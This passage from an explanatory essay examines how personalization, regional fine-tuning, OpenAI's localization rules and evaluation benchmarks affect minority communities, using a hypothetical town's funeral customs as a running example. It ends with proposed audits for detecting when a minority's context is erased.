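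*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) points out that users may not know a model has profiled them or changed its answer as a result, in which case they can't correct a wrong guess. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given a user's profile or past conversations systematically left out useful options and amplified social stereotypes.

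The case for inference is that C's families may not know they need to mention their faith, and so may get advice that doesn't suit it. But a weak cue can justify asking about someone's faith without justifying advice that assumes it. Asking a member of A about religious timing wastes a few seconds, while telling him to bury his father by tomorrow could cause real distress.

### When users disagree with their community

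Correctly guessing someone's community isn't enough to determine what that person wants. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) built a large set of scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one, a guest in India would rather start eating while the food is hot than wait for the host. Models had to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

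Mistral almost always followed the custom, while Llama often allowed the personal preference. Naming a country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. An internal minority in Cairo would therefore get less support from these models than one in Chicago, just because of where they live.

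The researchers also asked people in five countries to judge the scenarios. Participants agreed with one another least when they judged their own culture, perhaps because outsiders may assume that everyone in a culture follows a custom that its members actually dispute. The models could match the majority's choices but not the level of disagreement among people, for which the correlation was at most 0.24.

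These scenarios force a choice that a chatbot can usually avoid. The daughter in C who wants to arrange her mother's funeral differently may need to know what the elders expect, if only to prepare for their objections. The model can explain the custom and then help her with her own plan. Her stated wishes should outweigh anything the model knows about her community.

### Could separate answers deepen division?

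Another worry is that people who get different answers will understand each other less. This worry comes largely from research on social media and recommender systems. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you* that there is still little evidence on personalized language models. In their trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a model for five days. Some used an ordinary model, some used one that had access to their earlier sessions, and some used one that had been given their answers to a long survey.

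In the trial, how close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization, though personalization did affect how they sought advice and what they disclosed. These results are mildly reassuring, but five days of relationship advice can't show what years of tailored answers about religion or politics would do. The trial also used information that participants had provided, so it didn't test personalization based on guesses about identity.

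Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small, which is a partial remedy because a few broad perspectives are less likely to create an echo chamber than a separate model for every user. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) suggests displaying different perspectives as distinct voices that users can challenge. For a funeral, the man could get his own community's advice first, with an option to see what other families do.

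The danger is greater for facts, such as who committed a massacre, than for burial customs, which is another reason not to adapt facts to local opinion.

### Choices that need one answer

Some conflicts remain even when every user gets a suitable reply. Suppose a devout sister and a secular brother each ask the chatbot about their father's funeral. It tells her to arrange the burial by tomorrow and him to take two weeks. Both find the advice acceptable, but the family can't follow both plans. A better model would tell each of them to check with the rest of the family at once, since a quick call keeps both options open and waiting may rule out the sister's choice.

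Public decisions raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a town's registry office closes at weekends, C's families may be unable to get the papers for a quick burial. The chatbot can tell them the opening hours but can't change them. Somebody has to decide whether to pay for weekend staff, and that decision will affect the whole town. If council officials use the model to draft the policy, giving each official a draft tailored to their views would only hide their disagreement until they meet. The town still needs a rule for combining people's judgments and a way to protect those who keep losing.

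### Systems that a community owns

In all of these methods, a company decides which perspectives its model can adopt. In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green propose many small AI systems that communities can own, inspect, correct and switch off. They call each one a Kami, after a spirit of place, and imagine them serving neighborhoods, schools, unions and faith groups. C's burial society could run one without needing approval from anyone in A, and give it the society's rules, its volunteers' phone numbers and the name of the cemetery that opens on a holiday.

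This deals with omission more directly than any voting rule, but a small local system will probably be less capable than the largest models, and the burial society has to keep its phone numbers current. The local system also helps only people who know it exists. A man who has lost touch with his community may ask ChatGPT on the night his father dies, so the general model still needs a decent default answer.

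Ownership also raises the question of who speaks for C. If the elders control the system, there may be no outside developer able to object to what they put in it. Tang and Green concede that local scope is "not proof of community control", and they want affected people to be able to contest outcomes and force repairs. They present their proposal as a complement to work on the largest models, not a replacement. That seems right for C, because its members could still ask one of those models if the elders' system failed them.

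## What has regional fine-tuning changed, and for whom?

Few community groups, such as burial societies, can build a chatbot, but governments, universities and companies now adapt existing models for whole countries and languages. They usually start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, because training a large model from scratch costs more than most countries will pay. A national model can keep foreign norms from being imposed on a country, but it can also give the country's majority a new way to impose its norms on everyone else who lives there.

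### Ways to adapt a model

In continued pretraining, developers extend a model's original training with local text, such as newspapers and websites. This improves the model's knowledge of the local language and facts, but the model also picks up whatever views the text favors.

Fine-tuning on local value data uses far fewer examples, often built from surveys. Developers can adjust the whole model or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. This takes little compute, sometimes only minutes on a single chip.

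A deployer can also leave the model alone and put local instructions in the system prompt.

Retraining the whole model changes the answers for everyone who uses it, while a deployer can apply an adapter or a system prompt only in certain countries. But if the deployer applies it to a whole country, the change also affects every minority living there.

### Forty values for Sri Lanka

About three-quarters of Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, most of them Buddhist. Tamils and Muslims are the largest minorities, and a long civil war between the state and Tamil separatists ended in 2009. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) set out to teach models this society's values.

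The researchers began with an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English that covered 51 candidate values. Most came from international questionnaires such as the World Values Survey. To find values missing from those questionnaires, they asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, what Sri Lankans value, and added 15 of the suggestions. The choice of local values therefore depended partly on models built in the United States and China.

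The researchers hoped for 385 respondents and got 205. They kept each value that more than half of the respondents endorsed, which left 40.

This is majority rule over a single pool of respondents. Of the 205 respondents, 162 were Sinhalese and three were Burghers, a small community partly descended from European settlers. If everyone answered, 64% of the Sinhalese could pass a value without anyone else's support, while a value that every other respondent endorsed would still need support from 37% of the Sinhalese.

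Muthugala and colleagues set the threshold at half because they feared that a two-thirds rule would remove values that are widely held but vary between communities. That concern is sensible, but the lower threshold still excludes a value that matters only to Tamils or Muslims, because four-fifths of the pool is Sinhalese.

The researchers compared ethnic groups afterward but did not use the comparison to choose the values. Politeness, family and hospitality had high support in every group. Support for spirituality varied widely between groups, but 56% overall was enough for spirituality to become a "Sri Lankan societal value" like the others.

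Some of the rejected values are surprising. Only 8% of respondents endorsed the survey's measure of anti-corruption and 11% its measure of democracy, though mass protests drove the country's president from office in 2022. The wording may explain this. Many people called "political freedom" unimportant when the researchers asked about it directly, but support was stronger when a question described a situation instead.

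The filter also seems to have let through values it should have excluded. Peace got 32% and wealth 46%, yet both appear in the list that guided the training material, and one of the published test questions is labeled "Peace".

### What the training material taught

To make training examples, the researchers took about 73,000 items from English-language Sri Lankan news outlets. GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, matched about 47,000 of them to values and turned them into roughly 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supports a Sri Lankan value. Google Translate then produced the Sinhala versions.

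Every explanation describes the situation as supporting a value, never as violating one. In one example, a university enforces court orders and brings in the police to deal with a student siege, and the explanation presents this as support for the Sri Lankan value of Authority. The students might have cited the right to dissent, which the project's own list includes under political freedom. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed stance leaves out trade-offs and conflicting norms.

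The list includes religious coexistence and equal treatment of languages, which matter to minorities, so its definitions worry me less than they otherwise would. Still, several definitions lean toward the majority religion.

In the survey, 95% of respondents endorsed morality, for instance, but the project defines it through the Five Precepts (the basic ethical rules of Buddhism), sexual modesty, karma or sin, and good citizenship. A Muslim who said in the survey that morality matters was not agreeing to that definition.

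The researchers tested each model with two system prompts, one appealing to universal human values and one meant to be Sri Lankan. In the Sri Lankan prompt, they told the model to answer according to "Sinhalese Buddhist customs", which describes only the majority. Averaged over all the models, this prompt raised accuracy on questions about authority from 54% to 62% and lowered accuracy on questions about equality from 70% to 65%.

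Tamil speakers helped choose the values in the survey, and Tamil students were among those who checked the test questions, but the project has no Tamil training data and no Tamil test. Muthugala and colleagues say the test does not fully cover Tamil-speaking settings, and they plan to add Tamil.

### The gains in Sinhala

The test has 1,000 questions. Each gives two statements, and the model must say whether the first, the second, both or neither can be justified. About half the questions come from a collection based on Sri Lankan government examinations, and Google's Gemini drafted the rest for people to check.

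| Model and method | Sinhala before | Sinhala after | English before | English after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, whole model | 49.1% | 80.1% | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, adapter | 49.1% | 84.1% | 72.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, adapter | 56.3% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, adapter | 65.5% | 40.8% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

The smaller Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, improved a lot in Sinhala, partly for reasons unrelated to values. Before training, the two Qwen models gave unusable answers 18% and 14% of the time, for example by ignoring the required format, and training nearly eliminated these. If the scoring counted unusable answers as wrong, the smaller model's accuracy on its usable answers, over both languages, rose from about 75% to 86% when the whole model was trained. The larger model's stayed at about 75%, so it mainly learned to answer in the right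 format.

The training data also contained 50,000 general exercises in Sinhala, and the paper reports no run that used only those. Part of the gains may therefore come from general training in the language.

Aya-Expanse, Cohere's multilingual model, got much worse after fine-tuning. Muthugala and colleagues blame the training recipe, which they had not adjusted for each model. The tuned Aya model wrote the best English explanations of any model they compared, so it may have learned to explain values without learning to choose between statements.

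Gemma-4-31B, a larger Google model with no Sri Lankan tuning, had the best score in Sinhala, 95.5%. Judging by this test, a school in Colombo that could afford to run it would gain little from the tuned models. Local tuning makes more sense for small models that run on cheap hardware, and on present evidence it helps people who write in Sinhala.

### Helping Americans at the expense of elderly Chinese people

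*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) measured how tuning affects people in other countries who use the same model, which a single national project can't show. The study described 63 types of person by country, sex, age and education. It had models answer a survey question 100 times as each type, rating from 1 to 10 how important God is in one's life.

They then compared the models' answers with those of real people of each type, measuring how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible mismatch.

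One of the models, Bielik, was built by a Polish open-source group, and its five worst-matched types were all American. The researchers trained an adapter on how Americans of these types had answered 236 survey questions unrelated to religion. Training took under 14 minutes, and the match on the question about God improved for all five types, by an average of 16.8%.

| Types of person | Number | Better | Worse | Average change in mismatch |
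|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans used in training | 5 | 5 | 0 | −16.8% |
| Other Americans | 12 | 6 | 6 | +6.3% |
| Slovaks | 23 | 20 | 3 | −10.4% |
| Chinese | 23 | 3 | 20 | +50.2% |

The adapter pushed answers up the scale for almost everyone. This could benefit Americans and Slovaks, who average 6.7 and 6.4 on this question, but Chinese respondents average 2.8. The mismatch for Chinese men over 65 with little education rose by 251%.

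The Slovak gains offset much of the Chinese loss, so the average change across the 58 types not used in training was small and not statistically significant.

The 50% figure looks worse than it is in one respect. The Chinese types started with the lowest mismatch of the three countries, 0.17, and ended at about 0.25, still slightly below the Americans' 0.28. Someone who cares about equality between countries might even prefer the new model. It is the wrong choice for the worst-off group, though, because the highest mismatch among the original five targets was 0.37, and after training the worst-matched type, those elderly Chinese men, was at 0.44.

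A second run failed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the five types it matched worst, all Chinese, and its match with four of them got worse. Its match with other Chinese types also got worse, while its match with most American types improved. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model's size and its earlier preference training were responsible, but they could not separate the possible causes.

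The study covers only one question and three countries, with Slovakia standing in for Poland, which was not in the survey wave. It also has the model answer as a survey respondent, which is different from advising one. Still, the mechanism plausibly applies well beyond religion, because training an adapter only on one group's answers does nothing to preserve the model's answers for other groups.

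A developer can take two precautions with fairly little effort. It can include examples from other groups in the training data, so that changes to the model's answers for those groups count as errors. It can also load the American adapter only for Americans, though it then has to know who is American. Neither would help dissenters within the target groups, because the training data recorded only the most common answer of each type.

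### Do local models predict their own countries better?

Supporters of national models often assume that a model made for a country will understand its people better than a general one. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading general models with three localized ones: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite for Russian and Airavata for Hindi.

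Each model first answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey in English, with no country mentioned. The researchers then asked, in the local language, how someone from a particular country would answer. The score is how much closer the model's answers moved to those of real respondents, and a negative score means they moved further away.

| Model | Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | Russia | India (in Hindi) |
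|---|---|---|---|
| Localized model | −0.022 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.114 | 0.081 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.121 | 0.064 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.088 | 0.032 | 0.042 |

None of the localized models beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and only Airavata came close to any of the general models. The results were closer with other prompts. YandexGPT slightly outscored GPT-5.4 when the models had to answer as if they were Russian, and Airavata did so when the user mentioned being from India.

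This result counts against the idea that a model labeled as local must have local knowledge, but the score measures only how far a model moves from its own starting point. A model that already answered like an Egyptian would have little room to improve and would score near zero, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5.4's final answers are closer to Egyptians' answers than Jais's are. The localized models are also much smaller than the leading general ones, so it's hard to tell whether local training failed or small models are worse at forecasting.

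The human data in the comparison also has gaps. The Indian figures cover only people interviewed in Hindi, which leaves out those interviewed in Tamil or Bengali. And a model can correctly predict that most Egyptians call religion very important, yet still fail to give a Coptic Christian family in Cairo the help it needs when someone dies.

### Regional programs and the languages they choose

Some programs cover several countries. SEA-LION, run by the national program AI Singapore, adapts open models for Southeast Asia, partly through continued pretraining. Its eleven core languages include Indonesian, Thai, Burmese and Tamil. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates Latam-GPT with partners across Latin America. The project began mainly with Spanish and Portuguese and left most work on Indigenous languages for later.

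The treatment of Tamil shows how much official status matters. Tamil speakers are a small minority in Singapore, but Tamil is one of the country's four official languages, and SEA-LION covers it. Tamil is also an official language of Sri Lanka, where its speakers make up a much larger share of the population. But LKValues covers only Sinhala and English in its first release, partly because good value data takes many resources to build. Southeast Asia has more than a thousand languages, and SEA-LION's core list leaves out Shan and Hmong, which no country in the region uses as its national language.

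Training a model in a language doesn't determine whose values it learns. Airavata's developers produced much of its training data by translating English instructions into Hindi, and some of the general Sinhala exercises in LKValues are also translations. A fluent translation can still reflect the assumptions of the Americans who wrote the original. Locally written text avoids that problem, but it comes mostly from people who already publish, and C's grandmothers may not be among them.

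### OpenAI's rules for governments

Most countries will probably adapt a leading company's model instead of building their own, which gives the company a say in what a government may change. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, February 2026) sets out that company's terms. At the time, OpenAI was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods, and was exploring pilots with other countries.

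OpenAI applies some limits, which it calls red lines, to every deployment. Its models may not enable severe harms such as persecution, terrorism or mass surveillance. Nobody may use them for targeted or large-scale exclusion, for manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. The red lines address persecution more explicitly than the floor Kazeev and Phan proposed.

For consumer products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises that localization will not affect the substance or balance of the facts, though it may affect language or tone. If a law requires leaving something out, ChatGPT must disclose in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds.

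These further promises may not cover the Estonian pilot. OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* only encouraged administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities, so it may fall under that weaker rule.

Estonia also has a large minority, about a quarter of its residents, who speak Russian as their first language. The government is moving Russian-language schools to teaching in Estonian, and a chatbot that follows the national curriculum will follow that policy. The government has a fair case, since students who don't learn Estonian have fewer jobs and universities open to them. But a 14-year-old who is struggling with physics may need an explanation in Russian right away, and OpenAI's rules don't specify whether a ministry could forbid the chatbot from giving one.

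### Testing the rules on a hostile majority

Estonia is a democracy with independent courts. Suppose instead that a government elected by Community A commissions a localized ChatGPT, and that A's relations with Community C are bad. The government makes four requests.

The government first asks the model to recommend A's funeral customs by default. The rule about facts doesn't clearly forbid this, because advising a family to wait two weeks is not a factual claim, and OpenAI names reflecting cultural norms and values as a goal of localization. A member of C could still ask for C's custom, unless the government also controls the developer's instructions. Those outrank the user's under the Model Spec, so C could lose the conditional answer as well as the default.

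Next, the government bans C's burial society and requires ChatGPT to stop naming it. Under the February rules, ChatGPT would tell a grieving man that it had left out some information about burial services because of the law. That is much better than silence, since he knows to ask elsewhere, but he still doesn't know whom to call.

The third request is to deny that A's militia once massacred members of C. The February rules seem to forbid this, because localization can't change the substance of facts. The October 2025 Model Spec was less firm. It said that localization should never override any principle ranked above a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule, except to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ranks truthfulness and objectivity above guidelines, so the exception could apply to both. If the government passed a law against mentioning the massacre,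 ChatGPT might at least stop discussing it, with a notice explaining why.

The fourth request is for a list of users whose conversations suggest they belong to C. This crosses the red lines on mass surveillance and probably persecution, which have no exception for local law.

The red lines therefore protect C well against the worst abuses but hardly at all against ordinary disadvantage. The term "exclusion" might cover some harms in between, but OpenAI does not define it in its list of red lines. One reader could count a curriculum that never mentions C as large-scale exclusion, while another could count it as normal schooling.

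OpenAI has a reasonable defense of the legal exception. A company that ignores a country's laws may have to leave, and C's members would then lose the chatbot along with everyone else. They may be better off with a model that leaves things out, if users are told what is missing. But national majorities normally bind minorities through legislation, so an exception for law weakens the limits on localization just when C most needs them. Tocqueville saw this danger in a majority that chooses the legislature.

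### Who writes the rules now

OpenAI has since revised the document, announcing a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. A particular exception may still not have survived, so the third request would need checking against the 2026 wording.

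Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports two new defaults that could affect minorities directly, one on supporting human agency and one on following relevant social norms. The second could help or harm a family from C living among A, depending on whose norms the model treats as relevant. A new subsection on using context, including earlier conversations and memories, might lead the model to follow C's norms if the family has mentioned its faith. If it hasn't, the easiest guess is that the family shares the norms of the country's majority.

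OpenAI's staff decide such questions. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from teams such as research, policy, legal and global affairs approve the final text after considering public feedback. A government that wants a localized model can negotiate directly with the company. The February announcement does not mention consulting minorities in a partner country, so C's members may first learn of an agreement when the model's answers change. OpenAI could give them an earlier say by publishing each country's adaptations before launch and inviting minority organizations to test them.

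## How can anyone tell whether a minority context has been erased?

People may notice when a model starts giving them worse advice, but its developer mostly sees summary scores, which can stay exactly the same. For example, retraining might change how many people in each community accept the default burial answer without changing the total.

| | A (55%) | B (35%) | C (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
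| Before | 75% | 85% | 50% | 76% |
| After | 79% | 87% | 21% | 76% |

Small gains in A and B cancel the collapse in C, because a one-point gain in A offsets a 5.5-point loss in C. If approval in a community that is 2% of the population fell from 50% to zero, overall approval would drop by only one point.

### Four measures of loss

The most direct alternative is approval by group, which means asking members of each community whether they accept the answer and reporting each community's results separately. This detects imposition well, since people usually know when advice offends them, but it is less good at detecting omission. A young man from C who has never arranged a funeral may approve of the neutral answer because he doesn't know what it leaves out, so the developer should also ask people who have arranged one.

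The worst-off group's score is the lowest of these approval rates, and here it falls from 50% to 21%. This score can be misleading when there are many small groups. If 20 groups all had a true approval rate of 70% and the developer asked 20 people in each, the lowest result would typically be around 50% by chance.

A third measure is the distance between the model's answers and a group's survey answers. One common version, called total variation distance, is

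½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P(y) is the share of the group that gives answer y and Q(y) is how often the model gives it. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a complete mismatch. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend checking separately for answers that have disappeared.

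A short distance between a model's answers and public opinion isn't necessarily a good result, either. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that researchers who make this comparison don't argue that the public's mix of opinions is neutral.

The last measure is coverage, the share of a group's distinctive principles that reach the final constitution. An auditor could call a principle distinctive if at least 70% of the group supports it and support elsewhere is at least 30 points lower. If C has eight such principles and two are included, coverage is 25%. The auditor should then check whether the model follows those two.

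### Twenty people

All four measures need enough people from each group. In a survey of 1,000, a group that makes up 2% of the population has about 20 members. The usual 95% margin of error for an approval rate p among n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If half of a sample of 20 people from a community approve, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Even if all 20 approve, as many as 14% of the community might still object.

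Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. For a margin of 5 points, the developer needs about 384 members of the group, and an ordinary random sample would need about 19,200 people to include that many.

**Oversampling** is much cheaper. The developer recruits more people from the small group than its share of the population, then gives their answers less weight in the overall figure. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents come from the 2% group, the group's margin of error falls from 22 points to 7, while the margin for the whole population rises only from 3.1 to about 3.4. A developer that has already paid for a survey of 1,000 people therefore has little statistical reason not to oversample.

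The main cost is finding the people. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) paid participants $13 an hour. At that rate, a half-hour survey of 19,200 people would cost about $125,000. Screening the same people with a one-minute question, then surveying only the 384 minority members, would cost about $6,700. Neither figure includes platform fees, translation, or recruiting people who don't join online panels. Screening also requires people to disclose their religion or ethnicity, which may be dangerous for some of them.

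**A dedicated panel** is a group of community members whom the developer pays to test each new version. The developer doesn't have to screen new people each time, and changes are easier to measure because the same people judge the old and new versions. But people drop out, and those who stay may become unusually familiar with chatbots. If the developer recruits through C's burial society, the panel may also have few members who disagree with the elders.

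Partial pooling is a cheaper statistical technique that pulls a small group's result toward the overall average to reduce noise. Auditors should use it with care here. If 30% of C's sample approves and the overall rate is 76%, weighting the two equally would give an estimate of 53%, which removes half the difference the audit was meant to find. Wu and Bodhwani accept pooling for small groups if researchers state their assumptions, and they want the number of people in each group published beside its score.

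### GlobalOpinionQA and its successors

In 2023 Durmus and colleagues released GlobalOpinionQA, which became a standard test of whose opinions a model resembles. It combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center with records of how people in different countries answered. Researchers put the questions to a model and measure how far its answers are from each country's. Because the human answers are grouped only by country, the test can show that a model's answers are far from Nigerians' but not whether they are further from those of Nigerian Christians or Nigerian Muslims.

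Newer studies test more recent models and separate several things that a single distance combines. Wedgwood and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 13 combinations of language and country. Its average distance from people's answers was 0.343 when it answered in English with no country mentioned. Telling it in the local language that the user came from the country reduced the distance only to 0.336. Asking it to predict how someone from the country would answer reduced it to 0.270.

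GPT-5.4 therefore had more information about national opinion than it used when a user merely mentioned a country. Leaving this information out may be right for a question about gender roles, but it would be a mistake for a question about funerals.

These distances can't be expected to reach zero, because the model gave only one answer to each question. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, the closest single answer is still 0.4 away. Refusals also make the models harder to compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a usable prediction only 79% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4, so its slightly better improvement score is based on fewer questions.

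A model can also be moderately close to every country by giving similar answers for all of them. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed all countries close together, near the middle of almost every cultural scale, and adjusted its scores to account for this. Chae and colleagues found similar flattening, which was strongest with the prompting method that most often had the best ordinary distance scores.

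### Tests of the range of views

Another kind of benchmark checks how many of the public's views appear in one reply. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans and asked each of them three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own opinion, rated how well the replies of eight models represented it, and voted on one another's statements. Software then grouped the participants into viewpoints according to their votes. A viewpoint counted as covered if its holders rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

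The score is the share of viewpoints that a reply represents. Participants held six viewpoints on gun control, so a reply that represented only the largest, held by 61% of people, and a mixed position held by 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters and would give the same reply 0.66. The unweighted score is better for detecting erasure because the weighted one barely changes when a rare view disappears.

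On the unweighted score, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Choosing the best of the eight replies for each viewpoint raised coverage only to 0.69. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the exact scores are out of date, but the method still works.

The benchmark is less useful for small communities. About 60 people answered each question, so a community that is 2% of the population would have had about one member among them on average, and none on roughly three questions in ten. The benchmark can show that a reply leaves out an opinion, but not that the reply fails a community.

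Seven of the models had also appeared in an earlier study of political slant. Those that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer views (correlation −0.41). Seven models are too few to rule out chance, but the neutral burial answer shows how an answer can seem neutral while leaving views out.

Human ratings are slow to collect, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. Its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.88. Scores from automated judges are easy to compare wrongly because the judges' instructions can differ. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* changed the instructions to suit replies that contain several views, and treats the results as a separate, adjusted test. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions, so a model acting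 as judge might credit a reply for including C's custom when the reply mentions it only to dismiss it.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real discussions into separate claims and counts how many a model's reply covers. Models covered fewer claims once the user had revealed a belief. A narrower reply may suit a man who names his faith and wants its burial rules, but it could leave out other choices open to the daughter in C who mentions her family's faith. An audit should therefore test each question with and without a stated belief.

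Presenting more views isn't always better. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 disputed factual claims and found that none of four models reliably acknowledged the dispute. That failure matters where people recognize different legitimate authorities. But unless someone first decides which disputes are legitimate, a model could score well on a benchmark like this by treating the denial of a massacre as one more perspective.

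### Regional knowledge inside France

A model can't give C's families useful advice if it doesn't know their customs, so tests of local knowledge help to detect omission. Most of these tests compare countries or languages, but *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) focuses on one country, with 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from French documents. Volunteers checked a quarter of them, and another model screened the rest.

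The researchers tested 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. On average, they answered about 64% of questions correctly for Île-de-France, the region around Paris, and 52% for Centre-Val de Loire, just to its south. Corsica, which has the smallest population and its own language, came second with 60%. Apparently a small region can be well known because it is distinctive, while an ordinary one near the capital is overlooked.

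The ranking of regions was similar for French, European and general models, and the researchers conclude that the models' training text covers some regions better than others. That is plausible, but every model answered the same questions, so the pattern would look the same if the questions about Centre-Val de Loire happened to be harder.

Larger models do much better. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 95% correctly, though it perhaps helped that an earlier Gemini wrote the questions. The researchers don't break its result down by region. Its roughly 150 mistakes are probably spread across regions, but they could include all 137 questions about Centre-Val de Loire. CARTE also leaves out France's overseas regions, including Mayotte, where most people are Muslim, and it tests facts about places, not what the people there value.

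A model that doesn't know a local fact can answer wrongly or decline to answer. An accuracy score counts both as failures, but they affect the user differently. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in 11 language groups on 1,064 questions written from local sources. GPT-5.5 answered 55% correctly and 43% wrongly, and almost never declined. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 40% correctly and 22% wrongly, and declined 39%. A wrong answer about mourning may push another group's custom on a family, while a refusal leaves the family without help but lets them know to ask elsewhere.

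A low score in a local language doesn't prove that the model lacks local knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on general and local questions, in English and 13 other languages. The models did better on the general questions in English, which suggests that they understand English better. After the researchers subtracted that advantage, the models drew on local knowledge better in the local language than in English in 98% of the combinations of model and language tested. An auditor who finds poor results in Nepali should therefore ask some general questions in Nepali too. If the model also fails those, its main problem is understanding Nepali, and teaching it more about Nepali funerals won't fix that.

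### When the wording changes the result

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether survey-style measures of a model's culture stay stable when the format changes. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied the format without changing the meaning, either by reversing the order of the answers or by asking for an answer's full text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A change of format alone could therefore make a model appear to have moved from one country's values to another's.

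The same problem appeared in a simulated hiring task, where models rated cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters significantly changed its preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

An earlier study found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others, but it made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. Nobody should therefore report the forced choices as the model's settled values, although the model could still have a slight preference that appears only when it has to choose.

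Steering was unreliable too. Even with optimized prompts, the models' answers differed from people's answers almost twice as much, on average, as countries' answers differed from each other. Part of this difference may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may answer more consistently. But GPT-5.4's answers still depend heavily on how a question is framed.

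Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such tests are worthless. A difference deserves more confidence if it appears under many wordings, so an auditor should use several and publish all the results. Broad tests are also more reliable than narrow ones. When the researchers grouped countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six hardly better than chance, but the match became close as they added more dimensions. A finding based on one question about God is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats religious people in general. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish their plans before running a test, so that nobody can pick the most convenient wording afterward, and invite others to try to disprove the result.

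Measuring approval by group avoids much of this trouble, because the auditor asks people about the advice a model gives instead of asking the model about its values. People's ratings also depend on wording, but the auditor can keep the wording the same before and after training.

### A before-and-after audit

The audit starts when the developer collects judgments. The developer should record each group's judgments separately, along with the exact question, the answer options, and the number of participants. It should also keep individual responses so that an auditor can regroup them later. Because someone could misuse these records to identify members of minorities, an independent organization should hold them and publish only totals.

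Next, the developer logs what each step removes. A log for a constitution might look like this:

| Stage | All statements left | C's distinctive statements left |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,000 | 20 |
| After moderation | 300 | 8 |
| After the vote | 100 | 1 |
| After merging duplicates | 75 | 1 |
| Relevant to at least one training prompt | 70 | 0 |

Moderators kept 40% of C's statements, compared with 30% overall. The vote then removed seven of C's remaining eight, although a third of all statements put to the vote survived. C's last statement reached the constitution but could not affect the model, because none of the training prompts mentioned a death. Without the log, C's members might blame the moderators, even though the developer needs to change the voting rule and add prompts about funerals.

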